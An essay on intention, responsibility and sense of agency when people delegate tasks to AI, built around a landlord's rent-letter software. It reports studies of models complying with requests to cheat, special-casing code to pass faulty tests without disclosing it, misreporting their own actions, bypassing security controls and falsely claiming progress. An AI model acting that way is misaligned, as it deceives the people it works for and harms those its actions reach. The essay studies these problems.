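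Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), describe an artist who lets an AI tool draw part of a picture. When someone asks about the shading, the artist can say only that this is how the AI rendered it. Zhang and Varshney accept that people who work together often don't know the reason for each step either. A sailor can haul a rope without knowing the plan, but the captain knows it and shares the sailor's purpose. They think AI cannot take the captain's place because it is not conscious. But Maya doesn't seem to need a conscious AI. She would be in a much better position if the AI reliably told her that it had mentioned the reference, and why.

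### Plans, actions and proxies

The philosopher John Searle distinguished a prior intention, which is a plan to do something, from an intention in action, which a person has while doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who waves an arm without planning to, and so has only the intention in action. In case 2 Maya has both, since she plans to collect the rent and intends to send the letter as she sends it. In case 4 she is asleep when the AI sends reminders under a standing permission, so she has only the prior intention.

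Anscombe would have resisted this division. Richter explains in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)* that she took an intention to be an aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it. Searle thought that intentions cause actions but have to do so in the right way. Roderick Chisholm's example shows why. A nephew is so agitated by his plan to kill his rich uncle that he drives badly and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The plan caused the death, but the nephew did not kill his uncle intentionally.

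In case 2, Maya specifies so little about how to get the rent that almost any method would fit her plan. The less she specifies, the harder it is for her to say that something went against that plan. In case 5, however, she had asked for courtesy, so the threat of court action clearly went against what she planned.

In *Proxy Agency* (2017), Kirk Ludwig describes giving someone power of attorney to manage his investments. When that person buys shares for him, Ludwig counts as buying them. He intentionally manages his investments through the proxy, but he does not intentionally buy those particular shares, because he left that choice to the proxy. In the same way, Maya intentionally pursues the arrears through the AI, but she does not intentionally threaten the reference.

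The comparison is imperfect because Ludwig's proxies accept their role and the people they deal with recognise it. *Proxy Responsibility*, an article that builds on his account, also describes a proxy as someone who acts intentionally on another's behalf. Software probably cannot accept a role in this sense, and the tenant may believe that Maya wrote the letter herself. If the AI is not a proxy, it is more like a tool, and Maya has sent a letter without checking what her tool produced. She did not intend the threat on either view, but if the AI is a tool, it is harder for her to describe the threat as someone else's choice.

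### What Maya expects and what she avoids finding out

All these accounts excuse Maya from intending the threat because she did not know about it. But people can know more or less about what an AI will do for them:

- A result is intended if Maya aims at it, either for its own sake or as a means. The rent is the obvious example.
- A result is foreseen if she expects it without aiming at it. She may be sure that some tenants will find any reminder upsetting.
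- A result is foreseeable if she does not expect it but a careful manager would. An AI that has only a deadline to meet might well press too hard.
- A result is deliberately unexamined if she suspects it and avoids finding out. Suppose payments double and a colleague remarks that the tenants seem frightened, and Maya decides not to open the folder of sent letters.

Philosophers disagree about whether people intentionally bring about the results they foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose job is to pump a household's water, and who keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He doesn't want to hurt anyone, but the entry counts him as poisoning the household intentionally. Anscombe thought the poisoning is not intentional if he cares only about his wages, but she added that this would not clear him of murder. Either way, a person can be guilty of something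 without intending it.

Deliberate ignorance is common, at least in experiments. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had people choose between getting six dollars while a stranger got one, and getting five dollars each. About three quarters chose the equal split. Other participants saw only their own payoffs, but could click a button to see the stranger's for free. Nearly half didn't click. A meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) found that about 40% of people in such experiments avoid free information about how their choices affect others.

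Anscombe's test works poorly for such people. If Maya never opens the folder, she can truthfully say that she did not know what was in the letters, though only because she took care not to know. Another of Anscombe's points is more useful. Someone who does one thing in order to bring about another must treat "but that won't work" as an objection. So we can ask how Maya would react if she learned that every letter had been gentle. If she would complain that the software was too soft to be worth paying for, she was relying on threats, but if she would be relieved, she was not.

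### Asking for dishonesty without saying so

People might prefer vague instructions because they offer plausible deniability, the ability to claim credibly that one did not know or did not mean it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a series of experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

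In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple machine to report for them.

| Condition | What the person did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
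| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from: honest, partly inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal dial | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 801 people but let those in the three machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in Study 1. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, the vaguer methods did not attract more people. There is therefore little sign that people sought an excuse to be dishonest, though many used one when they had it.

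The figure for the dial needs care because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would also look honest about 14% of the time. However, random turning would put only one person in seven at full profit, and *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

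Vagueness cannot explain the whole pattern. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even with explicit rules, when participants had to spell out every false report. This fall, which Köbis and colleagues had not predicted, suggests that having a machine make the report matters by itself. The idea that people were avoiding the discomfort of an explicit lie rests mostly on their behaviour. The researchers asked participants about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment but found no clear pattern in the answers.

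### Putting the request into words

In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human and once for a chatbot. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating. That share is similar to the result with explicit rules and far below the result with the dial. There was no evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human.

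Study 4 replaced the die with a tax on money that participants had earned in the experiment, with 35% of declared income going to the Red Cross. People who instructed a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, against 85.0% for people who instructed a human. This difference is real but small, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that people treat AI as a more suitable accomplice than another person.

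Ordinary language can be as vague as a dial, yet people exploited that vagueness less than they could have. This may be because they had to write the request themselves, whereas with the dial they could choose dishonesty as a ready-made setting without describing it. If so, a slider in Maya's software that runs from "considerate" to "effective" might lead to harsher letters than an empty text box would.

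People followed instructions to cheat much less often than GPT-4 did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act on the instructions and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that people complied with 42% of requests for full cheating in the die task, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax task, people complied with 26% and GPT-4 with 61%. The most effective way to reduce the models' cheating was to end the user's prompt with a sentence that forbade misreporting die rolls under any circumstances, but somebody would have to write such a sentence for every task.

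*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) connects this behaviour with the "zone of indifference", a term from research on organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without moral scrutiny. An AI model's safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model complies within them. If Maya drops a hint to a human assistant, the assistant may ask whether she means it, and she then has to decide. An AI that acts on the hint without asking lets her avoid that conversation.

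These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all obsolete by the end of 2026. No published study seems to have repeated the die-roll experiment with current models. The nearest evidence comes from coding tasks with a faulty test that no honest solution can pass. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 2,640 attempts at such tasks by 44 model versions, which cheated 64% of the time, nearly always by writing a special case into the code. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cheated in every attempt, and Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, cheated in 80% of its attempts. But the four Claude models released from July to October cheated only once in 240 attempts, and almost always disclosed the problem with the test.

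These results may not carry over to die rolls, because nobody had asked the models to cheat. That makes the results more worrying for Maya in one respect, since a model can choose dishonest means to a goal she stated innocently. She also might not find out. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) ran a similar experiment on a handful of models. Three of them, taken together, clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of the attempts in which they cheated.

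### Whether vagueness removes the intention or hides it

In the die task, a participant's pay depended only on the numbers the machine reported, so they could earn more only if it reported numbers higher than the real ones. A participant who learned that the "maximize profit" setting would leave every report accurate would have had no reason to choose it. By Anscombe's standard, participants who chose it turned the dial to produce false reports, even though no word for lying appeared on it.

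They also seem to have understood the machines. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. But the first group did not intend any particular false report, since the machine chose which rolls to inflate. They were like Ludwig's investor, who means to buy shares but doesn't choose which ones.

Participants may have assumed that every setting was allowed because the researchers had supplied the dial. That could make them less blameworthy, but it would not show that they lacked the intention, just as a poker player who knows the rules allow bluffing still bluffs on purpose. So vagueness did not remove the intention here. It is harder to establish whether vagueness kept participants from recognizing their own intention, because their answers to the questions about guilt were inconclusive. Some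 may have avoided thinking about it, and others may have known what they intended but found it easier to turn a dial than to write a lie.

This doesn't apply directly to Maya. There are many honest ways to collect rent, so asking for rent is not a disguised request for threats. A short instruction is evidence of a hidden intention only when the person knows that honest means are unlikely to work. For example, if Maya tells the AI to get two months' rent by Friday from a tenant she knows has lost his job, she has left it little to try except pressure.

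Pricing software for landlords falls somewhere between the examples of the die and the letters. Köbis and colleagues cite a rental pricing algorithm that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and, according to a US Department of Justice lawsuit, ended up fixing prices. A landlord who subscribed meant to charge more. They could not learn how the program worked from the slogan alone, but a landlord who wondered why the rents of competing buildings always rose together, and decided not to ask, was avoiding the answer.

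A vague instruction can also reduce how much other people blame the person who gave it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. Participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average when the user had also specified the hacking, and at 50 when the user had given only the goal. They blamed the AI more in the second case. They were probably right to judge the user less harshly, because wanting money is innocent and the hacking was the AI's idea. But someone who hopes the AI will hack can also be blamed less by leaving the hacking out of the prompt.

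*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) provides some evidence that observers hold a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate is an AI than when it is another human.

### When the AI departs from what the person meant

People who use agents every day often have the opposite problem of an agent doing something they never wanted. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied "delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task differently than the user expected. They used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 accounts of such failures, which they divided into 23 categories.

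In 15.4% of these reports, the agent kept running without making progress. In another 13.0% it ignored explicit instructions, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. It misreported its own actions in 10.3%, for example by claiming to have updated a file it had not touched, and did things outside the task in another 7.5%. These are shares of complaints, not rates of agent failure, since users tend to post about striking failures and cannot post about ones they never noticed. The posts also came mostly from communities interested in coding.

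Many of these users had been explicit, so clear instructions do not guarantee the result the person intended. Complaints about agents that ignored instructions or plans did fall from 31% to 21% of reports over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models had become better at following instructions and that users had responded by handing over larger tasks. In a larger task, the user leaves more for the agent to decide.

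The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of the 23 categories. The failures they judged most serious, such as bypassing a security control, tended to be those they thought hardest to notice. These ratings were opinions about short scenarios, not measurements of what people miss, and people who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who had only imagined it did. Even so, the pattern suggests that a user can be honestly unaware of the most serious failures.

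This makes it difficult to tell what someone intended from what their agent did. One user in the Reddit posts had measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customer support tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were solved. A manager who wanted better numbers by any means would have got the same result from the same instruction. An outsider who saw only the instruction and the closed tickets could not tell the user from the manager.

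What people do afterwards is better evidence. One participant whose agent had made changes beyond the task threw the work away and redid it. After that, the participant wrote explicit limits into instructions and read every change before accepting it. If Maya finds the sentence about the reference, she can write to the tenant to withdraw it and tell the AI never to use it again. She would be correcting a mistake, as Anscombe's shopper does when the wrong thing turns up in the basket. If she leaves the sentence in next month's letters because it brought the money in, she can no longer say that she doesn't mean it.

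## Whether people feel that they are acting when they instruct an AI

Maya is probably more likely to go back and correct a letter if she feels that she sent it. Psychologists call the experience of causing and controlling an event through one's own action the sense of agency. People can have this experience when they caused nothing, and lack it when they did cause something, so it can't establish whether the letter is Maya's act or whether she meant every sentence in it.

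Part of the sense of agency is an immediate feeling. When Maya flips a light switch, she doesn't have to work out that she turned on the light, and she would notice the feeling mainly if the light failed to come on. A judgement of agency comes later, when she considers who or what caused something, perhaps because a tenant has complained. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found that the feeling and the judgement can differ when a computer carries out a person's instruction.

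### How to measure a feeling without asking about it

Researchers can measure the judgement with a questionnaire. The feeling is harder to study, because people start making a judgement when they have to describe it. Researchers usually measure it through an illusion about time called intentional binding. In 2002 Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras found that when people chose to press a key that produced a tone, the press and the tone seemed closer together in time than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move instead, they seemed further apart than they were.

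In some experiments, participants use a clock face like Libet's to report when each event seemed to happen. A quicker method is interval estimation, in which participants estimate the gap between the two events. If a tone comes 500 milliseconds after the key press and a participant says 420, the error is −80 milliseconds. A more negative error means stronger binding and so, in theory, a stronger feeling of agency.

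However, people underestimate long gaps more than short ones. To correct for this, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, calculated the error expected for each gap length and analysed only how far the actual error departed from it. Didion and colleagues used the same method. These departures normally average about zero, so if people score below zero for one gap, they have to score above zero for another. The scores can therefore show that people compressed one gap more than another, but not that they didn't compress the other gap at all.

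Researchers also disagree about what binding measures. The psychologist Marc Buehner argued in 2012 that it comes from seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not anyone intended anything. More recently, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* compared people acting alone, with a computer and with another person, and found no overall difference in binding. Participants who reported more agency showed stronger binding when working with a person, but not when working with a computer. Binding alone is therefore weak evidence of how people experience working with AI.

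### People who give orders and people who supervise machines

Pfister and colleagues tested people in pairs. A "leader" pressed a key whenever they liked, which produced a tone, and a "follower" pressed another key as soon as they heard it. In one of the two experiments, the follower's key press then produced a second tone. Leaders perceived the gap before the follower's key press as shorter than followers did, as if they had partly caused the follower's movement. For the gap before the second tone, leaders and followers did not differ. This suggests that people can feel they made someone act without feeling that they caused the result. But the second tone came after several other events, and the delay alone might have weakened any shortening of the perceived gap.

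Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, gave participants a more serious decision. Women in groups of three took turns as the commander, the person who carried out her orders, and the "victim", who received painful electric shocks. Each shock earned the others up to five euro cents. When participants chose freely and pressed the key themselves, they estimated the gap before the resulting tone at 437 milliseconds on average. When they gave spoken orders as commanders, they estimated it at 477, almost the same as when they only watched (475). Yet they rated their responsibility as commanders at 81.5%, which was not reliably lower than their 89% rating when they acted freely.

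Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly. They also point out that binding may depend on moving one's own hand, and these commanders only spoke. The weaker feeling did not consistently lead people to do more harm. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks than they gave freely, but in the second they ordered fewer.

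Automation can have a similar effect. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) studied people who supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its course to avoid conflicts. As *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* explains, participants had to choose a heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out, and the researchers automated this procedure to four degrees. The more they automated, the longer the gap between pressing the button and seeing the result seemed to participants. In this task, binding was also related to how much agency participants said they had. Didion and colleagues cite another 2012 experiment, in which Coyle and others found that a high level of computer assistance weakened people's sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals.

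### Giving an instruction to a computer

In their first experiment, Didion and colleagues replaced Pfister's follower with a computer and analysed results from 35 online participants. Participants pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random.

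Participants showed binding between their key press and the beep. The score was indistinguishable from zero for the gap before the voice and above zero for the gap before the square moved. By this measure, the feeling of agency faded along the chain of events and was already undetectable when the computer responded.

Didion and colleagues suspected that the beep had interfered and that participants did not care where the square went. For the second experiment, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost-like character moved left or right to win or lose ten points. This time, the 47 people whose results they analysed showed binding for the computer's response. The score for the gap between key press and voice was 42 milliseconds below zero. The score for the gap between voice and movement was 31 milliseconds above zero, but this was not reliably different from zero.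 Choosing the direction made no detectable difference to either score.

Choosing the direction did affect how far participants judged that they had caused the character to move. Didion and colleagues found that participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen, whether they had won or lost points. Participants who chose the direction therefore judged that they had caused an outcome over which the timing measure had detected no feeling of agency.

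The evidence about the feeling is less convincing than the evidence about the judgement. The gap before the voice begins with the participant's own key press, but the gap before the movement is between two things the computer did. People might fail to compress such a gap whatever instruction they had given. Didion and colleagues cannot rule this out because, unlike Caspar and colleagues, they had no condition in which participants only watched.

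The judgements, by contrast, seem to have been accurate. Pressing the other arrow would have sent the character the other way. The space bar also set the character moving, but in a random direction, and participants seem to have been thinking of the direction when they answered.

Neither experiment used a language model, and Didion and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to software that acts as a personal agent. Pressing the space bar also had no influence on the direction, whereas even a vague instruction influences what an AI model writes. In case 2, Maya asks only for the overdue rent by the end of the month, and the AI chooses wording to suit that goal, even in sentences she never thought about. She might reasonably judge that she caused the letter to go out, though she may be less sure that she caused its threat to the tenant's reference.

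Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility cannot rely on instinct. They recommend "friction", small obstacles that make people stop and think about their part in what happens, but their experiments didn't test whether it works.

### In control of work that feels less like one's own

People can also feel that they controlled how a piece of work was done without feeling psychological ownership, the sense that the work is theirs. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, measured both feelings in an experiment with current AI models. The 800 participants, recruited online and mostly not experienced negotiators, had 15 minutes to prepare to negotiate for a fictional charity that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. Their counterpart was a militia member who controlled access to the camp.

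Everyone received the same 15 documents, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the software. One offered only a place for notes, and another added a chatbot. The remaining two had a chatbot and an outline based on a handbook for humanitarian negotiators. In one, the AI filled in the outline before the participant began. In the other, the outline started empty, and the AI filled it in as the participant decided what to ask about.

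Afterwards, participants rated three statements about control on a seven-point scale, including whether they could decide which suggestions to use, revise or ignore. They also responded to three statements about whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether it reflected their own reasoning and whether they felt responsible for it.

| Version | Completed the study | Felt control (1–7) | Ownership (1–7) |
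|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 48.3% | 5.04 | 5.91 |
| Open chat | 54.6% | 5.11 | 5.52 |
| Analysis that the AI completed first | 45.1% | 5.12 | 5.23 |
| Analysis built at the participant's direction | 44.9% | 5.11 | 5.10 |

Felt control was nearly the same in every version. Ownership was 0.42 standard deviations lower with AI than without it, and 0.23 lower in the two versions with an outline than in open chat. Average ownership was still well above the middle of the scale, so most people who used AI probably regarded the work as largely theirs.

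People who directed the analysis reported slightly less ownership on average than people who received a finished one, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In their discussion, Ma and colleagues single out the directed version as having the lowest ownership and suggest this is because participants steered the work without writing it. That may explain why directing the AI didn't increase ownership, but the data give no good reason to rank either version below the other.

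The completion rates are another reason for caution. Of the 1,712 people who entered the study, fewer than half finished it and qualified for the analysis, and the share who finished differed between versions. If people who felt the software was steering them tended to give up, those who remained would report more control than the full group would have. Those who finished were similar across versions in age, education and experience, but they could still have differed in how they reacted to the software.

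Feeling free to reject the AI's suggestions also did not lead many participants to question them. Only 72 of the 2,992 messages they sent (2.4%) asked the AI to check, correct, defend or support a claim. This count leaves out any checking that participants did themselves, which they could have done using the outlines, since these linked claims to passages in the documents. Still, the control ratings measure what people believed they could do, not how often they did it.

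The fall in ownership is also hard to interpret because one of the three statements was about feeling responsible for the content. Participants who used AI may have felt less responsible, or equally responsible for content that sounded less like them. Ma and colleagues report only the combined score, so their results don't show which.

### Where ownership comes from

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Work tended not to feel like their own when they had only approved what the AI suggested. One respondent reported being "in the loop" but not "in charge". People felt ownership when they had led the work, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its output.

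People could feel that work was their own even if they couldn't have done it alone. When asked about the task they owned, only 42% of respondents said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Some had wanted for years to make illustrated books but couldn't draw, and they felt proud of the books that AI illustrated for them. Many of the disowned tasks were emails and formatting that people could easily have done but didn't want to.

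Only 52 people completed this survey. Wei and colleagues recruited them largely through their own networks, and most used AI heavily, so the percentages are not representative of AI users in general. The answers seem to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that directing the AI did not preserve ownership. One likely reason is that Wei's respondents described projects from their own lives, while Ma's participants had 15 minutes to work on a case chosen for them.

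People may also feel more ownership when they put more effort into a prompt. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Joshi and Vogel in which people who wrote longer prompts for a story felt that it was more their own. This increase levelled off as the prompt approached the length of the story. If the same is true of letters, Maya would feel more ownership in case 1, where she writes the prompt, than in case 2, where she supplies only a goal.

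Case 4, in which the AI sends reminders under a policy that Maya wrote, has a rough parallel in research on robots. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four kinds of household robot and to rate their expected sense of agency on a five-point scale. Compared with ratings for a robot they steered themselves, ratings were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted on its own after they had taught it the task, and about 2 points lower for a robot that an outside professional steered or one that acted on its own under the manufacturer's program. People may therefore lose less of their sense of agency when a machine follows their own instructions than when they let someone else give the instructions. However, the participants were young and had only imagined using the robots.

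### When the AI writes the goal

In case 3, the AI proposes the goal as well as the letter. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when AI chooses people's personal goals. Early in the year, 470 American adults who had made no New Year's resolutions were asked to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half, chosen at random, then wrote three goals of their own. The rest retyped word for word three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, so that both groups did some typing.

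The AI's goals were much better by the usual criteria, which are that a goal should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. They averaged 4.69 out of 5, against 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. But people who received the AI's goals felt much less ownership of them (4.19 against 6.22 on a seven-point scale) and less commitment to them (4.53 against 6.05).

Two weeks later, 332 participants returned and reported what they had done. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. People with AI-written goals also remembered them less accurately, although these goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

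Chi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ownership. Participants who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to act later, and in the researchers' analysis, ownership accounted for about a third of the effect on action. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to feel more or less ownership, so something else could explain both the feeling and the action.

One possible explanation is that the AI chose the wrong goals. The questions about the past year deliberately avoided goals, so the AI had to guess what each person wanted. Participants agreed less that its goals reflected what they truly wanted (4.92 against 6.30), and they could not edit or refuse them. In Frankfurt's terms, many of them may never have endorsed the goals, and people unsurprisingly do little about goals they don't hold. The experiment is good evidence that giving people finished goals can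 reduce their motivation, but it doesn't show that a goal suggested by AI can never become a person's own. Chi and colleagues leave open whether people would adopt such goals over a longer period.

The loss of ownership was about 55% larger for people with little general confidence in their abilities than for people with a lot. Chi and colleagues suggest that less confident people are also the most likely to ask AI for help.

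Rent collection is much less personal than a New Year's resolution, and in case 3 the AI does the sending. But suppose the AI proposes a payment plan and Maya clicks yes. Somebody still has to ring the tenant next month and adjust the plan if he has lost his job. Maya may be less likely to ring him if she has never thought of the plan as hers.

### How far to trust the feeling

Many people who use AI every day report that it makes them more capable. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants most commonly felt better able to shape their own lives, and many kept using AI after serious errors. One business owner relied on a chatbot to make a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her it had nearly finished. It failed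 ten hours before the meeting and she had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much elsewhere.

The study included only daily users, so it would have missed people who had stopped using AI because it disappointed them. Several of its researchers worked at Google, which sells a chatbot, but the team cautions that people who feel more capable may not have more power or keep their abilities over time. One participant was relieved that AI helped with his data analysis but worried when he noticed that he wanted to ask it for a simple sum.

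People can even feel agency over somebody else's movements, which *Social Agency as a continuum* calls vicarious agency. Didion and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Daniel Wegner, Betsy Sparrow and Lea Winerman in which participants kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter standing behind them reached through the sleeves of their smock. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, especially when they heard the instructions for a movement before it happened. Seeing a preview of the AI's letter might similarly make Maya feel in control, even on a morning when she would have approved anything.

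Judgements can be wrong as well. In a 2011 experiment in which people shared a task with a computer, Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall found no binding, but participants still judged that they had caused the outcome when the researchers told them they had. A monthly summary that congratulates Maya on "your 14 letters" might have the same effect. The feeling can also be weak when someone's part is large. Caspar's commanders gave longer time estimates, but the shocks were still their doing because they decided whether each one would happen.

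Feelings are more useful for predicting what people will do next. One of Wei's respondents barely understood the program AI had written for them and did not feel responsible for it. They expected to be annoyed if they had to fix it, so there is fairly good reason to doubt that they would maintain it well.

But Maya cannot tell from her feelings whether she is in case 4 or case 5. In both, she is asleep when the letter goes out, and she will feel equally in control until she learns that the AI has rewritten its instructions. She would find out more by changing an instruction and checking whether the letters change. If she raises the limit from 14 days to 30, tenants who are three weeks late should stop getting reminders. If she puts the word "courteous" back and the next letter still threatens court action, her instructions no longer control the letters.

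## Whether approving an AI's proposal is a decision

In case 3, Maya sees only a card with the AI's letter to the tenant in flat 6, and two buttons, yes and no. She has no instruction to change. When she clicks yes, the software logs her approval. If the tenant complains, her employer will probably cite the log as proof that a person made the decision.

Medicine has an older version of this problem. A signed consent form shows that the hospital followed its procedure, but the patient may have signed without knowing what the surgeon would do. In 1986 Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished consent that satisfies an institution's rules from consent by which a patient authorises the treatment. Maya's click satisfies the software's rules, but whether she decided anything depends on whether she settled, for reasons she accepts, that this letter should go out.

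### What a yes requires

To decide about the letter, Maya needs to understand it, know what else she could do, have time to think, be competent to judge it and be able to refuse.

Understanding the letter means knowing who will get it, what it tells them and what facts it relies on. Reading it covers only the first two, and some mistakes are much harder to see than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. Participants caught 82% of planted errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules about which emissions count. Maya would similarly be more likely to notice a wrong flat number than a late fee that the lease doesn't allow.

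Adding an explanation to the card might not help much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to check. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce this tendency and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

The card also gives Maya only two options, a letter or no letter. Unless she thinks of an alternative herself, such as offering instalments, she has decided only that sending a letter is better than not sending one. That is still a decision, but a smaller one than her employer will attribute to her.

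Time matters partly because of anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to whatever figure or suggestion a person has just seen. Researchers often measure how much someone relies on advice like this:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) averaged 0.51 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's advice and 1 means adopting it completely. An expert whose first estimate was 20 and who then saw an AI estimate of 40 would typically end up near 30. Experts moved toward the AI's estimate whether it would improve their assessment or make it worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

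Competence gives only some protection against accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so these rates don't transfer directly to hospitals. But the experiment is good evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

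Good results with AI also don't prove that the person is competent. People can do a task well with an AI without being able to explain or repeat the work on their own, a point *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026) makes about students. A year without complaints about the letters would not show that Maya can recognise a bad one.

Finally, clicking "no" has to stop the letter, and refusing must not be unreasonably hard for Maya. Even a little extra work can matter. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong marked fewer as wrong than those who only had to click. Refusing is also more work for Maya if "no" opens an empty page for her to write her own letter while "yes" clears the card. It would be worse if her manager asked for a reason every time she refused. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference in the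 experiment, but participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors.

These conditions come in degrees, and a reminder about one late payment needs less thought than a threat of eviction. People also approve many things on trust. A manager may sign accounts without checking the sums because she has decided to rely on the experienced bookkeeper who prepared them. Maya might likewise have read the AI's first fifty letters closely and decided to trust it with ordinary reminders. Her later clicks would then carry out that decision, much as the standing permission does in case 4. It matters whether she understood which letters she was trusting the AI to write and whether she would notice if they changed. If she neither examined the letters nor decided to trust the AI, her clicks are not decisions about the letters or the policy.

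### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

The card shows Maya the AI's answer before she has thought of her own. Researchers have tested whether it helps to reverse that order.

An early test with professionals was *Who Goes First?* by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), which used an image classifier from before the public release of ChatGPT. Nineteen veterinary radiologists decided which of 33 possible findings appeared in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image, while the other eight recorded their own view before seeing them and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The gap came mostly from non-urgent findings.

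Those who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. They took no longer overall. With only 19 participants, the difference in agreement is weak evidence by itself.

Later experiments used advice in ordinary language. Dong Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate mistake, such as treating a pupil who rarely spoke in class as uninterested despite evidence of careful work. Trainees who saw the AI's advice first copied the mistaken plan and reason in 47% of cases, compared with 26% for trainees who first recorded their own answer. When the advice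 was bad, trainees who judged first were about as accurate as a group who had no AI. When the advice was good, the order made no reliable difference, but the experiment could not rule out a modest disadvantage to judging first.

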